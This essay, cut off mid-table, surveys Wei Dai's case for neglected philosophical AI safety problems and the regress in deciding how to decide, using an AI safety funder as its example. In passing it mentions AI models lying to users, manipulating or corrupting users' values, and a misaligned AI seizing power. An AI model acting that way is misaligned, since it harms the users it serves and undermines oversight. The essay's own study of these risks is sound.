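Dai gave no examples of illegible problems in the original essay because he feared that readers would fail to understand an example or dismiss it, then argue about it instead of the general point. The omission frustrated several readers. One considered himself easier to persuade than a typical official, but still could not tell whether the essay described a real danger or excused idle speculation. He described a possible world in which the most important problems are mostly the obvious ones and leaders release AI regardless. In that world, Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from the most important work.

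Dai then listed problems he had spent years trying to explain. Some are philosophical, such as how to make decisions and what makes anything right or wrong. Others concern AI's effects on its users. For example, AI may corrupt people by making them immensely powerful, and it may manipulate their values, even unintentionally. Dai says some of the problems have become more legible over time. This is mildly encouraging for his approach, but it also suggests that problems can become more legible without a change in the field's priorities.

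He was surprised that nobody seemed to have written the argument down in two or three decades of work on AI risk, and took this as a sign of how badly people think about strategy. A commenter replied that its core was already in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris. As the commenter understood it, Shlegeris looked for problems that AI companies weren't yet working on but would recognise by the time they were ready to release a transformative AI. Someone who does the research early can then give the companies a solution when they want one.

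If leaders will come to see the important problems without much help, Shlegeris's approach makes sense, because the research takes years and persuasion is largely unnecessary. Otherwise, Dai's does. Leaders will probably notice some problems unaided and miss others. A model that lies to its users will eventually embarrass the company that sells it, but a mistaken theory of ethics might never produce an incident that anyone recognises as a failure.

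A commenter suggested another advantage of waiting. The most valuable safety research might come just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can reproduce the danger in an experiment and test remedies. Dai's comparison holds only if the illegible problem is as easy to make progress on as the legible one, as he says. In practice, people usually find it easier to work on a problem they understand.

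### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai had long had one class of hidden problems in mind, those of philosophy. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argued that a good long-term future depends on correct answers to many hard philosophical questions. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, from the same month, he described philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. He expected a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas to waste value on an astronomical scale. For example, if it wrongly decided that digital minds cannot suffer, it might create billions of miserable ones without noticing the mistake.

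Dai knew of five ways in which things could go right, assuming that everything else about the AI goes well:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI so that it can find the answers.
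3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or runs simulations of people who do the reasoning.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress before colonising space, and people spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy.
5. The AIs are corrigible, which means that they accept correction from their users. Enough users care about philosophy, and the AIs keep them safe until they find the answers.

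If each way had an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 67%. But Dai thinks the same obstacles hinder several of them. Competition between companies makes it hard to take time over philosophy, poor coordination makes a worldwide halt unlikely, and people may lose their good values before they finish thinking. He concludes that success is harder to achieve than even people who worry about AI tend to think.

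One commenter objected that a list of the only possible ways to solve a problem usually reflects a lack of imagination. His example was quantum field theory, which Soviet scientists rejected for years because of an apparently fatal mathematical flaw. Others developed the theory anyway, and it now makes extraordinarily precise predictions, although nobody has removed the inconsistency. Dai answered that the list included only the approaches he and others had thought of. He added that finding only difficult approaches after a long search is evidence that the problem is difficult.

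Another commenter distinguished a pretty good future from the best possible one. People might live happily for millions of years without settling what they owe to the rest of the universe. Dai accepted that there was a significant chance of getting lucky in this way but did not want to rely on it.

### Rohin Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, who had earlier questioned the success figures of meta-level charities, planned to discuss the argument in his alignment research newsletter. He thought almost nobody was working on the problem and it deserved more thought. But he was most optimistic about the fifth way, which he expected to "just work" if researchers solved alignment and enough of the people overseeing AI cared about philosophy.

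Dai replied that a corrigible AI could corrupt its users' values, by accident or because somebody wanted it to. Shah thought overseers who worried about this could tell the AI to be careful. He saw deliberate corruption as a problem of incentives, and so a job for policy researchers. Dai then pointed to a dilemma about who should control the AI. If companies compete for customers, their AIs will have to satisfy users who may not care about philosophy. If the AIs answer to a few careful overseers instead, those people will hold enormous power, which could corrupt them too.

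Shah's best counter was that a corrigible AI could help people solve metaphilosophy, so the work would be easier later than it is now. Dai doubted this because solving metaphilosophy is itself philosophy, and he thought an AI built by people who had made little progress on the subject would probably help little with it. Shah saw no argument for that last step. He thought people could build an AI that had a skill without understanding the skill themselves, and he expected AI systems to end up with roughly the same mix of abilities as humans.

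They also disagreed about whether AI would speed up technology more than philosophy. Dai thought it would, because engineers can test a design and use the results to train an AI, while philosophers have no comparable test. Customers might also pay more for technical skill. Shah pointed out that an AI can learn from the large amount of writing philosophers have put online. Dai allowed that AI might acquire philosophical ability for the same mysterious reason that humans did, but he asked what people would do if it did not, and how they would know whether an AI's philosophical help was misleading them.

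Shah called part of this a strong argument for Dai's position. He removed the optimistic remark from his newsletter because he had no good arguments for it, though he remained optimistic. Neither showed whether the fifth way would succeed. But Dai showed that it needs more than an obedient AI, and Shah gave a reason to leave some of the philosophy until AI can help. Whether waiting is wise depends on how soon people would have to act on the answers.

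### Up a ladder to metaphilosophy

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai described how he came to care about the subject by moving "up a meta ladder". He became interested in science at about 10 and in the philosophy of science at 15. At 20 he thought probability theory explained how science works, but he ran into puzzles about forgetting and people who might have copies. At 25 he looked for help in decision theory, where he made some progress but didn't solve the subject. By 35 he was asking what philosophers are doing when they produce a decision theory, a question in metaphilosophy. At 45, having made little further progress alone, he was asking why almost nobody had joined him.

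Each step seemed obvious to Dai, but he later thought that 90–99% of the people who had come that far dropped out at each one. Four steps lead from science to metaphilosophy. If 90% of people drop out at each, one in 10,000 arrives, and if 99% drop out, one in 100 million does. The small number of people working on metaphilosophy therefore need not mean that many others considered and rejected it. A commenter thought that perhaps a few hundred people a year do follow this path, but become philosophy graduate students and settle for publishing in good journals.

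Dai also described four unnamed people in AI safety who had thought about the problem, but was not reassured by their responses to it. One expected the first advanced AI to gain a big lead and create digital copies of human minds, which could then do the philosophy. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy and was too busy to discuss it. The other two took the problem seriously but spent most of their time on different work.

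The longest critical reply came from Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company. He had climbed a similar ladder and then "jumped back down". He complained that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up at metaphilosophy, and that a category that contains everything is usually a sign of confusion. He added that there might not even be a correct way to do philosophy. Dai had also considered that possibility and wished more people were studying it.

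Leahy mainly objected that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep testing their ideas against reality. He expected to clear up more of his philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking in isolation. He thought that just as physicists need particle accelerators to learn about the foundations of matter, someone who wants to understand the foundations of philosophy needs to persuade people, build technology and fail at difficult tasks.

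Dai asked which philosophical questions Leahy expected to settle this way, and who had ever done so. Leahy spoke of better practical judgment and a clearer idea of his own values, but named no philosophical problem that a company had solved. Leahy's objection is still serious. Some interpretability researchers changed course after years of disappointing results, but a person who is wrong about metaphilosophy may never get such a correction. The lack of feedback makes errors harder to find without making the questions less important.

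Leahy also thought urgent problems should come first. He feared everyone would die unless people made rapid progress on regulation and AI safety. He wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies may use to train a model, which would also give people more time for philosophy. Dai replied that extinction is not the worst possible outcome. He was somewhat more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by an AI that was aligned only in a narrow technical sense. He also thought metaphilosophy was less likely to do harm than anything else he could work on in AI.

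Dai objected to Leahy's plan to gain time through a pause, because most people who want a pause justify it by the danger that AI will deceive its makers and seize power. If researchers solve that problem quickly, or seem to, the justification disappears while the philosophical problems remain. Leahy accepted that the plan gains only some time, but thought that time was worth having. The objection is close to the argument about legible problems that Dai published two years later, and it applies even if Leahy is right about what is urgent. A campaign for a pause could give more than one reason from the start.

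### Whether AI could do the philosophy

In the same exchange, a commenter asked why language models, which had turned out to be good at so many other tasks, should be worse at philosophy. Dai replied in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that he was not sure, but that relying on them to be good at it by default was very risky. He argued that people often fail to recognise good philosophy, so they could reward a model for bad arguments. His example was Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice, to which many professional philosophers give an answer he thinks is wrong. He wants a theory of good philosophical reasoning that would let people build a better philosopher than themselves and give them reason to trust it.

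Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer and visiting scholar at Forethought, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* He agrees that people generally cannot verify answers to philosophical questions, and that this is the biggest part of the difficulty. He still thinks it reasonably likely, though not guaranteed, that AI can do good philosophy.

On Forethought's podcast in 2026, Dai and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of the best systems will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. They also asked whether a good future requires agreement about philosophy or only well-designed institutions. If institutions could keep mistakes small and reversible, an AI would not need to get every answer right before people relied on it.

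A later Forethought episode discussed whether anyone could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, since people struggle to judge work beyond their own level. An AI might repeatedly evaluate its own reasoning, but Moorhouse doubted that this would work well enough. People could still use AI for philosophy. A model can point out a contradiction that its users missed, and they can check it themselves. They would have much less basis for judging its advice if it were to accept a surprising moral theory and reorganise the world around it.

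### Telling leaders that something is missing

Few officials will ever study decision theory, and Dai's list of neglected problems is long. In the discussion of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he suggested that the most important illegible problem may be a more general one, that leaders probably do not realise they should consider more than the legible problems when making decisions. Someone could try to persuade them that there are probably serious problems they cannot see, whatever they turn out to be.

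A warning about unseen problems would still apply after a breakthrough on any particular problem. Dai thinks that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, relies too much in its argument on the danger that a misaligned AI will seize power. If someone removed that danger, leaders who expected other, unseen problems would still have a reason to hold back.

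However, leaders cannot tell from such a warning when they may proceed, because there could always be another problem that nobody has noticed. Dai proposes that humanity stop developing AI now, search patiently for the considerations it has missed, and try again only when it seems to have found all the most important ones. Leaders could not confirm that directly, but they could track how often researchers still discover serious problems that nobody had thought of.

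## The regress of deciding how to decide

Dai's patient search for missed considerations would need a method. People could disagree about which method to choose, and then about how to settle that disagreement. Economists and philosophers have studied the general problem for decades, mostly with examples about shopping, saving and running a firm.

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Under standard decision theory, people should act on everything that follows from what they know. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the person should work it out, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking without paradox. Comparing the effort of a calculation with its benefit also takes thought, and someone could ask whether that comparison was worth making.

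### From the grant to the method

*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives a simple notation for the regress in bounded rationality, the study of how people with limited time and mental ability should decide. In Thorstad's example, someone is deciding how much to save for retirement. The options in the first problem, D0, are amounts of money. D1 adds ways of deciding on an amount, D2 adds ways of picking among those, and so on. Each problem keeps the options of the one before, so someone facing D2 can still just save $5,000.

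A funder choosing between two AI safety research agendas faces the same series.

| Problem | What it adds | Examples for a funder |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | What to do | Fund interpretability, or fund AI control |
| D1 | How to decide | Ask a panel of researchers, or have forecasters predict which agenda will produce useful results |
| D2 | How to pick a way of deciding | Check panels and forecasters against past grants, or ask other funders which they trust |
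| D3 | How to pick a way of comparing methods | Hire a statistician to design the check, or copy a design from medicine |

Suppose an adviser tells the funder to find a better method for choosing grants before making one, because a better method will improve every grant it ever makes. That is a reason to move from choosing a grant (D0) to choosing a method (D1). But a better way of choosing methods will improve every method the funder ever uses, so the same reasoning leads to D2, and from there to D3. The argument seems to get stronger at each level, since a higher-order choice affects more of the choices below it. It applies at every level, so it gives no reason to stop. A funder that had to finish each higher choice before starting the one below would never make a grant.

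In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000), the French economist Philippe Mongin describes a test that the advice "improve the choice first" fails. He calls a use of a principle reflectively coherent if people reach the same conclusion when they also apply the principle to the way they are using it. A funder who follows the advice studies methods now and makes the grant later. But if the funder also applies the advice to the study, the funder has to put off the study too.

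An endless series can be harmless, however. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used one to attack the idea that an intelligent act always owes its intelligence to earlier planning, because that planning would need planning too. Mongin thinks Ryle was too quick to treat the regress as a problem. Game theorists often assume, without harm, that all players know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on forever. Mongin calls a regress of decisions harmless if the recommendation stays the same from some level upwards, and vicious if it never settles.

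### Whether the recommendations settle

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) tried to show that economists can describe limited reasoners despite the regress. He starts with a choice between $100 and a prize that depends on a hard calculation, such as nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. A person can read this rule without knowing which prize it gives. Lipman treats both results as possible in the person's mind, although one is logically impossible, and he treats thinking as ruling out the impossible one.

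The person could take either prize at once, try the calculation on a computer or buy a book of algorithms first. The person may not know how well any of these will work, which creates new uncertainties and new ways to reduce them. Lipman asks whether this process can produce a complete list of options, one that includes every way of reducing the uncertainty about everything on the list. If U(O) is a person's uncertainty about a set of options O, and W(U) is everything the person could do when facing uncertainty U, including thinking about it, then the list is complete when O = W(U(O)). Mathematicians call this a fixed point, because another round of the process adds nothing.

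Going through D1, D2, D3 and every other finite level is generally not enough. Someone could plan to do one calculation about the uncertainties at the lowest level, then one about the next level, and so on without end. That plan draws on every finite level, so it appears at none of them and becomes an option only once they are all on the list. Lipman therefore continues the sequence with transfinite numbers, which let mathematicians go on counting after an infinite series. He proves that a long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point if there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the uncertainty a single calculation can reveal. Without a limit, any description of the uncertainty about the possible calculations would leave some of them out.

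A funder with a deadline does not need most of this machinery. If it can take only a limited number of steps, and each step has finitely many possible results and concerns finitely many uncertainties, the ordinary sequence of finite levels already leads to a complete list.

The economist constructs the sequence to describe a person's situation fully, and nobody has to think through it before acting. Lipman then assumes that people choose whatever looks best to them on the complete list, since it is hard to see why anyone would do otherwise. On this account, a funder that makes a grant without first studying methods has judged the grant to be the better option.

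The funder cannot use the model to check whether that judgment was correct. Lipman takes people's perceptions as given, however mistaken they are, and proves that a complete list exists without showing how to construct one. A funder that wrongly believes priorities research is worthless chooses optimally, in Lipman's sense, when it buys none. Lipman called how people form such perceptions an important and difficult question, and left it open. He also pointed out that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so some doubt remains even when the list is complete.

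Mongin reached a less comfortable result by considering the cost of decision rules. In his model, a rule assigns a decision to each possible state of the world. He imagines a firm that sets its output according to the wage rate and pays programmers, at the same wage, to calculate the best output. Once the firm counts the programmers' pay, a different rule may be better. Finding that rule also costs money, which the firm can count only at the next level, so the calculation at each level leaves out its own cost.

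Suppose a funder is choosing between a grant for interpretability and one for control, and the better grant is worth $10 million to it. A rule that requires investigating which is better costs $1 million to run, while a fixed rule, such as "always fund interpretability", costs $100,000. If the funder ignores these costs, its best rule is to investigate and then fund the better agenda. Once it counts them, it would do better to adopt the fixed rule that picks the better agenda, which leads to the same grant and saves $900,000. But it has to investigate to know which fixed rule that is. The cost of investigating has moved to the choice of rule, and trying to avoid it there raises the same problem one level up.

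Mongin shows that if a rule costs more the more distinct decisions it includes, the recommendations settle only when the original best rule is constant, which for a funder means that the same agenda is best in every state of the world. Thorstad notes that a constant rule is typically irrational because it ignores evidence. The regress is therefore harmless only for funders that had no need to investigate which agenda to choose.

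This is less damaging than it sounds. If all fixed rules cost the same, only the rule for reaching the grant in the example changes, not the grant itself, so a funder that cares about the grant could stop at any level. Mongin's proof also assumes that the same unknown quantity, the wage in his example, affects costs at every level, and he says the regress would change completely without that link. The cost of comparing panels with forecasters probably has little to do with which AI agenda is better. Mongin called his case an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and thought it worked only if defenders of optimisation carry the burden of proof.

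### Reasons to stop

Some routines for deciding how to decide always come to an end. Mongin mentions one in which people calculate the best choice up to some level and then keep that answer at every level above, though he admits it may be grossly inefficient.

In 1983, the social theorist Jon Elster recommended stopping in much this way. According to Thorstad, Elster thought people should at some level stop deliberating and act by satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Someone booking a hotel this way might want a room under $150, within five miles, with three stars and breakfast, and would look at rooms one at a time and take the first that qualified. A funder could likewise take the first method of choosing grants that costs less than $200,000, takes less than three months and has worked for somebody else.

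Thorstad does not see how this ends the regress. The funder has to set the price limit, choose the order in which to look at methods and decide when to lower its standards if nothing qualifies. People often deliberate about such choices, and they can ask how to deliberate about them. A funder that stops thinking also has no guarantee of ending up with something good enough.

Thorstad also objects to treating "good enough" as the test of a right choice, and not only as a way of searching. The philosopher Michael Slote described a home-seller who asks a satisfactory price although she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad finds it hard to see how turning down free money could be rational. A funder that knows of a better method at the same price has no more reason to refuse it than the seller has to refuse the extra money. Where projects differ greatly in value, an acceptable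 one might do a tenth as much good as the best.

Elster's advice is still close to what many organisations do. The board meets on a fixed date, so the staff use the method they used last time. That ends the deliberation but does not explain why it was reasonable to stop there.

Holly Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asked whether there is a regress problem at all. People don't need to make infinitely many decisions before they can act, because they often act from habit or use the first method that comes to mind, without deciding how to decide. The remaining problem is about justification, and the philosopher Hanti Lin states it that way in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014). People do stop at some finite point, and he wants to explain what makes it rational to stop.

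Lin argues that people may stop deliberating about how to decide once further deliberation no longer obviously beats one of the available acts. They don't have to prove that acting is best. For example, a funder with two promising grants and a vague proposal for a study of decision methods may go ahead with a grant. But if the funder has been choosing by coin toss and could learn a well-tested method from a colleague in an afternoon, it should learn the method first. Lin connects his solution with the theory of adaptive rationality, which holds that a rule of thumb is rational if it suits the environment where people use it.

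This is a sensible standard for everyday choices, but whether more thought is "obviously" worthwhile depends partly on how much thinking someone has already done. Dai worries about problems that nobody notices, and a field that stopped thinking whenever the gain from further thought was not obvious would probably keep missing them. People also learn which rules of thumb suit an environment from their successes and failures there, but AI safety funders seldom find out whether they prevented a catastrophe.

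### Judging each order separately

The regress depends on the assumption that a choice is reasonable only if the person reached it by a reasonable method and chose that method reasonably too. Thorstad's own solution, which he calls level separation, drops this assumption. He judges the decision at each level by its own benefits and drawbacks.

In the version he uses as an illustration, funding interpretability is the right choice if no other available grant has a higher expected value, regardless of how the funder chose it. Asking a panel is the right way to decide if no other way has a higher expected value after counting fees, delay and staff time. The same test applies to checking panels against past grants. The answer at each level doesn't depend on the answer at the level above.

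The right answer to a high-order question may be to do nothing. Thorstad's example is twelfth-order deliberation, which could be too demanding and unreliable for anyone to attempt. He adds that people may face only the first few orders as real choices, because they cannot respond to reasons at higher orders. In either case, a funder does not have to solve an infinite problem before it makes a grant, and D0 and D1 are both well-posed problems.

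Because the standards are separate, a person can decide well at one order and badly at another. Thorstad illustrates this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people reason badly and say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. But quick reasoning is usually reliable, and checking every quick answer would waste a great deal of effort. It can therefore be rational to let quick answers stand, even though this leads to occasional mistakes.

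A funder might make 100 grants of $100,000 each, ten of which will be worthless. A thorough review would identify the worthless ones but would cost $20,000 per grant. Reviewing every grant would cost $2 million and save at most $1 million, so the funder is right not to do it, even though it will make ten bad grants. Reviewing every grant would save money if more than a fifth of the grants were worthless or if each review cost less than $10,000.

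A critic who finds ten bad grants has therefore not shown that the funder should have put more effort into deciding. Likewise, even if too many AI safety researchers chose interpretability, it doesn't follow that they should have put more effort into choosing.

Level separation also resolves the apparent paradox in the economist Frank Knight's 1921 remark that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" where deliberation takes more effort than it is worth. Thorstad would say that the decision not to deliberate is rational, though the resulting act may not be. He still holds that a rational choice is the best one available, but the best method may be a crude rule of thumb once the effort it saves is counted. Elster's funder may be right to take the first acceptable method, if the gain from a longer search would not justify the effort.

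Another part of Thorstad's view is more favourable to people who want to work on how others choose. He thinks philosophers pay too much attention to what people do and too little to how they decide. He gives the example of a mother who borrows too much because she is busy at work and worrying about how to pay for food, schooling and electricity. Her family loses its home. Borrowing so much was a mistake, but she may have divided her attention as well as anyone could, and Thorstad thinks that in most contexts this deserves at least as much emphasis as the mistake. However, this is advice about what theorists should study, and a funder could accept it without spending more on its own methods.

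Level separation offers little guidance. The funder still has to estimate whether a study of methods is worth its cost, and it can do so well or badly. Thorstad can reply that he is describing what makes a choice correct, not a calculation that people must perform first. He cites research suggesting that people often monitor their own thinking by feel. When a puzzle has a tempting wrong answer, as the bat and ball puzzle does, people take longer and feel less sure of their answers than they do with similar puzzles that lack one.

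A grantmaker could use unease in the same way, as a quick signal to examine a proposal for longer. This may not work well, because grantmakers rarely discover what a rejected project would have achieved, whereas people have practised arithmetic for years and learned which of their answers were wrong.

Level separation also gives no overall verdict. A funder that asks whether it acted well gets one answer about the grant, another about the panel and a third about its decision not to look for something better than a panel. Thorstad regards this as an advantage. He criticises solutions built on Lipman's model for letting a good choice at the top make everything that follows from it rational, which would hide the mistake in the bat-and-ball case. Separate answers are also more useful to a funder that wants to improve, because they show which decision was at fault. But they all rely on the same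 idea of what makes one option better than another, and people can be uncertain about that too.

### What another order costs

If a study at each order must be worth its cost, whether the meta level comes first depends on its costs and gains. Suppose a study at any order costs $200,000. A study of which grants to make (order 1) raises the value of the funder's grants by 10%. A study of how to do such studies (order 2) raises the gain from the order 1 study by 10%, and each higher order does the same for the one below it.

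| Order of the study | Gain on a $10 million budget | Gain on a $1 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 3 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| 4 | $1,000 | $100,000 |

The smaller funder should pay for only one study, and the larger one should go up to order 3, so a budget 100 times as large justifies only two more orders. But if each study added 50% instead of 10%, the larger funder should go up to order 12, where the gain would still be about $244,000. Thorstad picked order 12 as an example of deliberation not worth doing. The stopping point depends on how much each study improves the one below it, which cannot be determined by any argument about levels.

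Thorstad expects each further problem to take rapidly increasing effort to solve, with benefits that soon fall off. That seems likely for a person choosing a hotel, but he gives no figures for organisations, and the benefits need not shrink at every step. If a panel's rankings are no better than chance, another panel is worthless, but a study that revealed this and pointed to a better method could be worth far more. Such a discovery would justify going up one level, but the funder would need a new reason to go up another.

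Fees may be the smallest part of the cost if the funder holds back its grants until the studies are done. Suppose the value of safety grants falls by 20% a year, because less time remains for them to help, and each study takes three months. On top of its fee, each study then loses the funder about 5% of the value of its whole budget, which is about $500,000 for the smaller funder and $50 million for the larger. An order 1 study is still worthwhile for both. An order 2 study is now a mistake for both. The larger funder would lose $50 million by waiting to gain $10 million, and its size no longer helps because the loss from delay grows with the budget.

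The larger funder can avoid most of this loss by making grants while it studies its methods. If it spends its $1 billion evenly over five years, 95% of the money will remain after a three-month study, so an order 2 study would gain about $9.5 million for a fee of $200,000. Pausing all grants during the same study would lose tens of millions of dollars. A funder can therefore accept most of the case for better methods and still reject the advice to work on them before making grants.

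The regress is an objection only to the claim that higher-order questions always have priority. Christiano's case for priorities research goes up only one level, and it depends on how much the research improves later grants. Dai went several levels further, to metaphilosophy, but he gave specific reasons for thinking that the answers matter. Under level separation, he would need to show that progress in metaphilosophy would change what people do with AI, and would do so in time. Dismissing all meta-level work because it could go on forever is the opposite mistake, since a $200,000 study that adds $1 million in value is worth funding even if a study at order 12 would be useless.

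Funders can measure some of what they need to know, such as what each study costs, how long it delays their grants and how many later decisions use its findings. Before a study begins, they could also list the grants they would make, then compare that list with the grants they make afterwards. A difference would not prove that the new grants are better. But if a kind of study never changes the grants, funders have no reason to keep paying for it as a guide to grants, let alone to pay someone to refine it.

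## When the principles of choice are themselves in doubt

A funder with unlimited time and free advice could still face a regress. The examples so far compared grants by their expected value, but people disagree about what has value, and some doubt that averaging over possible outcomes is the right way to deal with risk. A funder that is unsure about either question needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty, and it may doubt that rule too.

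A grant might benefit only people who will live centuries from now. It is worth 10 units according to a moral theory that counts future people equally, and 0 according to one that gives no weight to people who do not yet exist. The funder thinks the first theory is 60% likely to be right and the second 40%. It could follow the more likely theory, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory, and treat the grant as worth 10. Or it could maximise expected choiceworthiness, which weights each theory's value by its probability, and treat the grant as worth 6. If another grant is worth 8 on both theories, the first rule favours the original grant and the second favours the alternative. The funder can assign probabilities to the rules as well, but then it needs a further rule for combining them.

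### When the figures converge

In 2021 the economist Philip Trammell proved that such a series of doubts can lead to a definite answer, even for someone who is never certain which rule is right. Suppose the funder is unsure at every level whether to use a hopeful rule or a cautious one. The hopeful rule gives the higher of two figures a weight of 0.6 and the lower a weight of 0.4, and the cautious rule reverses the weights. The funder applies both rules to the theories' figures of 10 and 0, then to the two results, and so on.

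| Order | Hopeful rule | Cautious rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the two theories) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5.04 | 4.96 | 0.08 |

Each further order divides the gap between the two figures by five. Only 5 lies between them at every order, so the funder can treat the grant as worth 5 without finding out which rule is correct.

The funder can settle most choices within the first few orders. If the alternative grant is worth 3 on both theories, both rules rank the original grant higher at order 1. If it is worth 4.9, they both do so at order 3. If it is worth exactly 5, the two grants are equally good, but the funder would never discover this by working through the orders one at a time. The funder would have to prove it, which is easy here because the two figures are always equally far from 5.

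The meeting point need not be halfway. In one of Trammell's examples, an act is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. One rule takes the expected value, and a more cautious rule takes the average of the expected value and the lowest possible value. With equal credence in both rules, the act's values under them are 1/2 and 1/4 at order 1, and 3/8 and 5/16 at order 2. At higher orders, the values converge on 1/3.

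Trammell's result has several conditions. At each order, the person may give credence to only a finite number of rules, and each rule must give every act a figure on a scale that all the rules share. That figure must be strictly between the lowest and highest of the figures the rule combines, unless these are equal. A small change in the figures that go into a rule must change its output only slightly. The same rule must also be correct at every order.

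Without these last two conditions, the gap may never close. If the compromises get smaller at higher orders, the gap could shrink from 10 to 7.5, then to 6.7 and 6.25, without ever falling below 5. Trammell therefore continues the series with transfinite numbers, as Lipman did for deliberation, and proves that the figures then meet.

### Rules that never compromise

If the hopeful rule instead always takes the higher figure and the cautious rule always takes the lower, order 1 gives 10 and 0, and so does every later order. The gap never closes, and the funder learns nothing by going to a higher order.

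Trammell calls such rules stubborn. A single stubborn rule can determine the choice even if the person thinks it very unlikely to be right. For example, someone might be 99% confident in expected value and give the remaining 1% to a rule that takes the lowest possible value. If an act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, its expected value is 0.99 at order 1, 0.98 at order 2, and below 0.0001 by order 917. Someone who trusted this series would therefore prefer a certain gain of 0.0001 to the act, a result Trammell finds deeply counterintuitive.

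He is somewhat reassured that compromise can spread too. If the rules are stubborn at nine orders out of ten, but at every tenth order the funder considers only the original hopeful and cautious rules, the gap still shrinks to a fifth of its size every ten orders. But he cannot rule out stubborn rules altogether, and he accepts that people may seldom be certain that the conditions for his proofs are met.

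Christian Tarsney (2024) argues in *Metanormative Regress* that the result is not a general solution. My Favourite Theory, a widely discussed rule, never compromises, because it always adopts one theory's figure. Other rules and moral theories rank acts without assigning numbers, or do not evaluate some acts at all. A perfect reasoner might also give some credence to infinitely many rules with no upper limit on the values they assign, which can prevent convergence even if every rule compromises.

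### Principles that bind whatever people believe

Tarsney prefers to stop the series early. He imagines a person who can reason instantly and at no cost, so the expense of thinking, which drove the earlier regress, plays no part. He then asks what would follow if principles of rational choice applied only to people who believed them, a view he calls internalism. His argument against it has three main steps:

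1. An act is rational only if some true principle permits it and applies to the person.
2. If internalism is true, a person who gives any credence to a rival principle that forbids the act needs a higher-order principle to settle the matter.
3. At every order, a reasonable person gives at least a little credence to some principle that forbids the act.

Together these imply that no act is ever rational, even for a perfect reasoner. Tarsney thinks this is absurd, so he accepts externalism, the view that at least one principle binds people whether or not they believe it.

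The second step is the easiest to resist. Andrew Sepielli, another philosopher, suggested that people may act on a principle as long as they are not consciously doubting it. He would not bet his life on what the strings of a guitar are, but he can play a chord without thinking about it. Sepielli conceded that this explains how people manage to act but leaves open whether they are being reckless. Another possible reply, which Tarsney mentions but does not try to refute, is that people may ignore very improbable rival principles. That might help someone who is 99.9% sure of one principle, but it does not help a funder split 60 to 40 between two.

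Tarsney also argues for externalism without relying on a regress. Any general account of rationality applies to everyone, including people who reject it. The only way to avoid this is to say that people cannot be wrong about what is rational, which has odd results. If a principle applied only to people who thought it at least 50% likely to be right, someone who thought it 47% likely could conclude with certainty that it did not apply to them.

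He gives this special status only to the enkratic principle, which says that people should do what they believe they have most reason to do. He takes it to mean that people who are unsure of their reasons should maximise expected choiceworthiness. The funder in the first example should therefore treat the grant as worth 6. It should do so even if it doubts that this is the right rule, because a doubt about what rationality requires is not a reason for or against the grant.

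Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, would stop the regress even earlier. They hold that the true moral theory binds everyone, so a person's doubts about morality don't change what they ought to do. Tarsney replies with a case from the philosopher Abelard Podgorski. A person considers two moral theories equally probable and can choose either a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes.

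| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | +1 | −2 |
| Theory 2 | −2 | +1 |

The gamble has an expected value of −0.5 on either theory, so the person ought to refuse it whichever theory is true. But suppose the person also knows that theory 1 is true if outcome A will happen, and theory 2 if outcome B will. The gamble is then certain to be worth 1. On Weatherson's view, the person must still turn down an option they know to be better. Someone who averages over theories and outcomes together correctly accepts the gamble.

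This is a strong reason to take moral doubt into account, but it gives a funder limited help in deciding how. Tarsney uses expected choiceworthiness mainly as an example. He leans towards a different version of the principle, and says that a version ignoring tiny probabilities would serve his argument about as well. These versions can rank grants differently. Suppose one grant is worth 10,000 on a theory with a 0.1% chance of being true and nothing otherwise, while another is worth 5 on every theory. The first has the higher expected choiceworthiness, 10 against 5, but a funder that ignored probabilities below 1% would choose the second. On Tarsney's view, one version is correct whatever the funder believes, and the funder may not know which. Thorstad's level separation has the same limitation.

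### The regress for designers of AI

The enkratic principle concerns a person who acts on their own beliefs. Developers who build an AI to make moral decisions about other people have a further problem, because those people disagree with one another and with the developers. Pamela Robinson (2025) says in *The AI-design regress* that designers should avoid arbitrary choices when people disagree about which decisions an AI should make and which methods would produce them. She argues that this requirement leads to a regress like the one about moral uncertainty.

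An obvious suggestion is to let the people affected vote. Suppose nine of them are choosing how a hospital's AI should assign its last intensive-care bed.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Best chance of survival | Longest wait | Lottery |
| 3 | Lottery | Longest wait | Best chance of survival |
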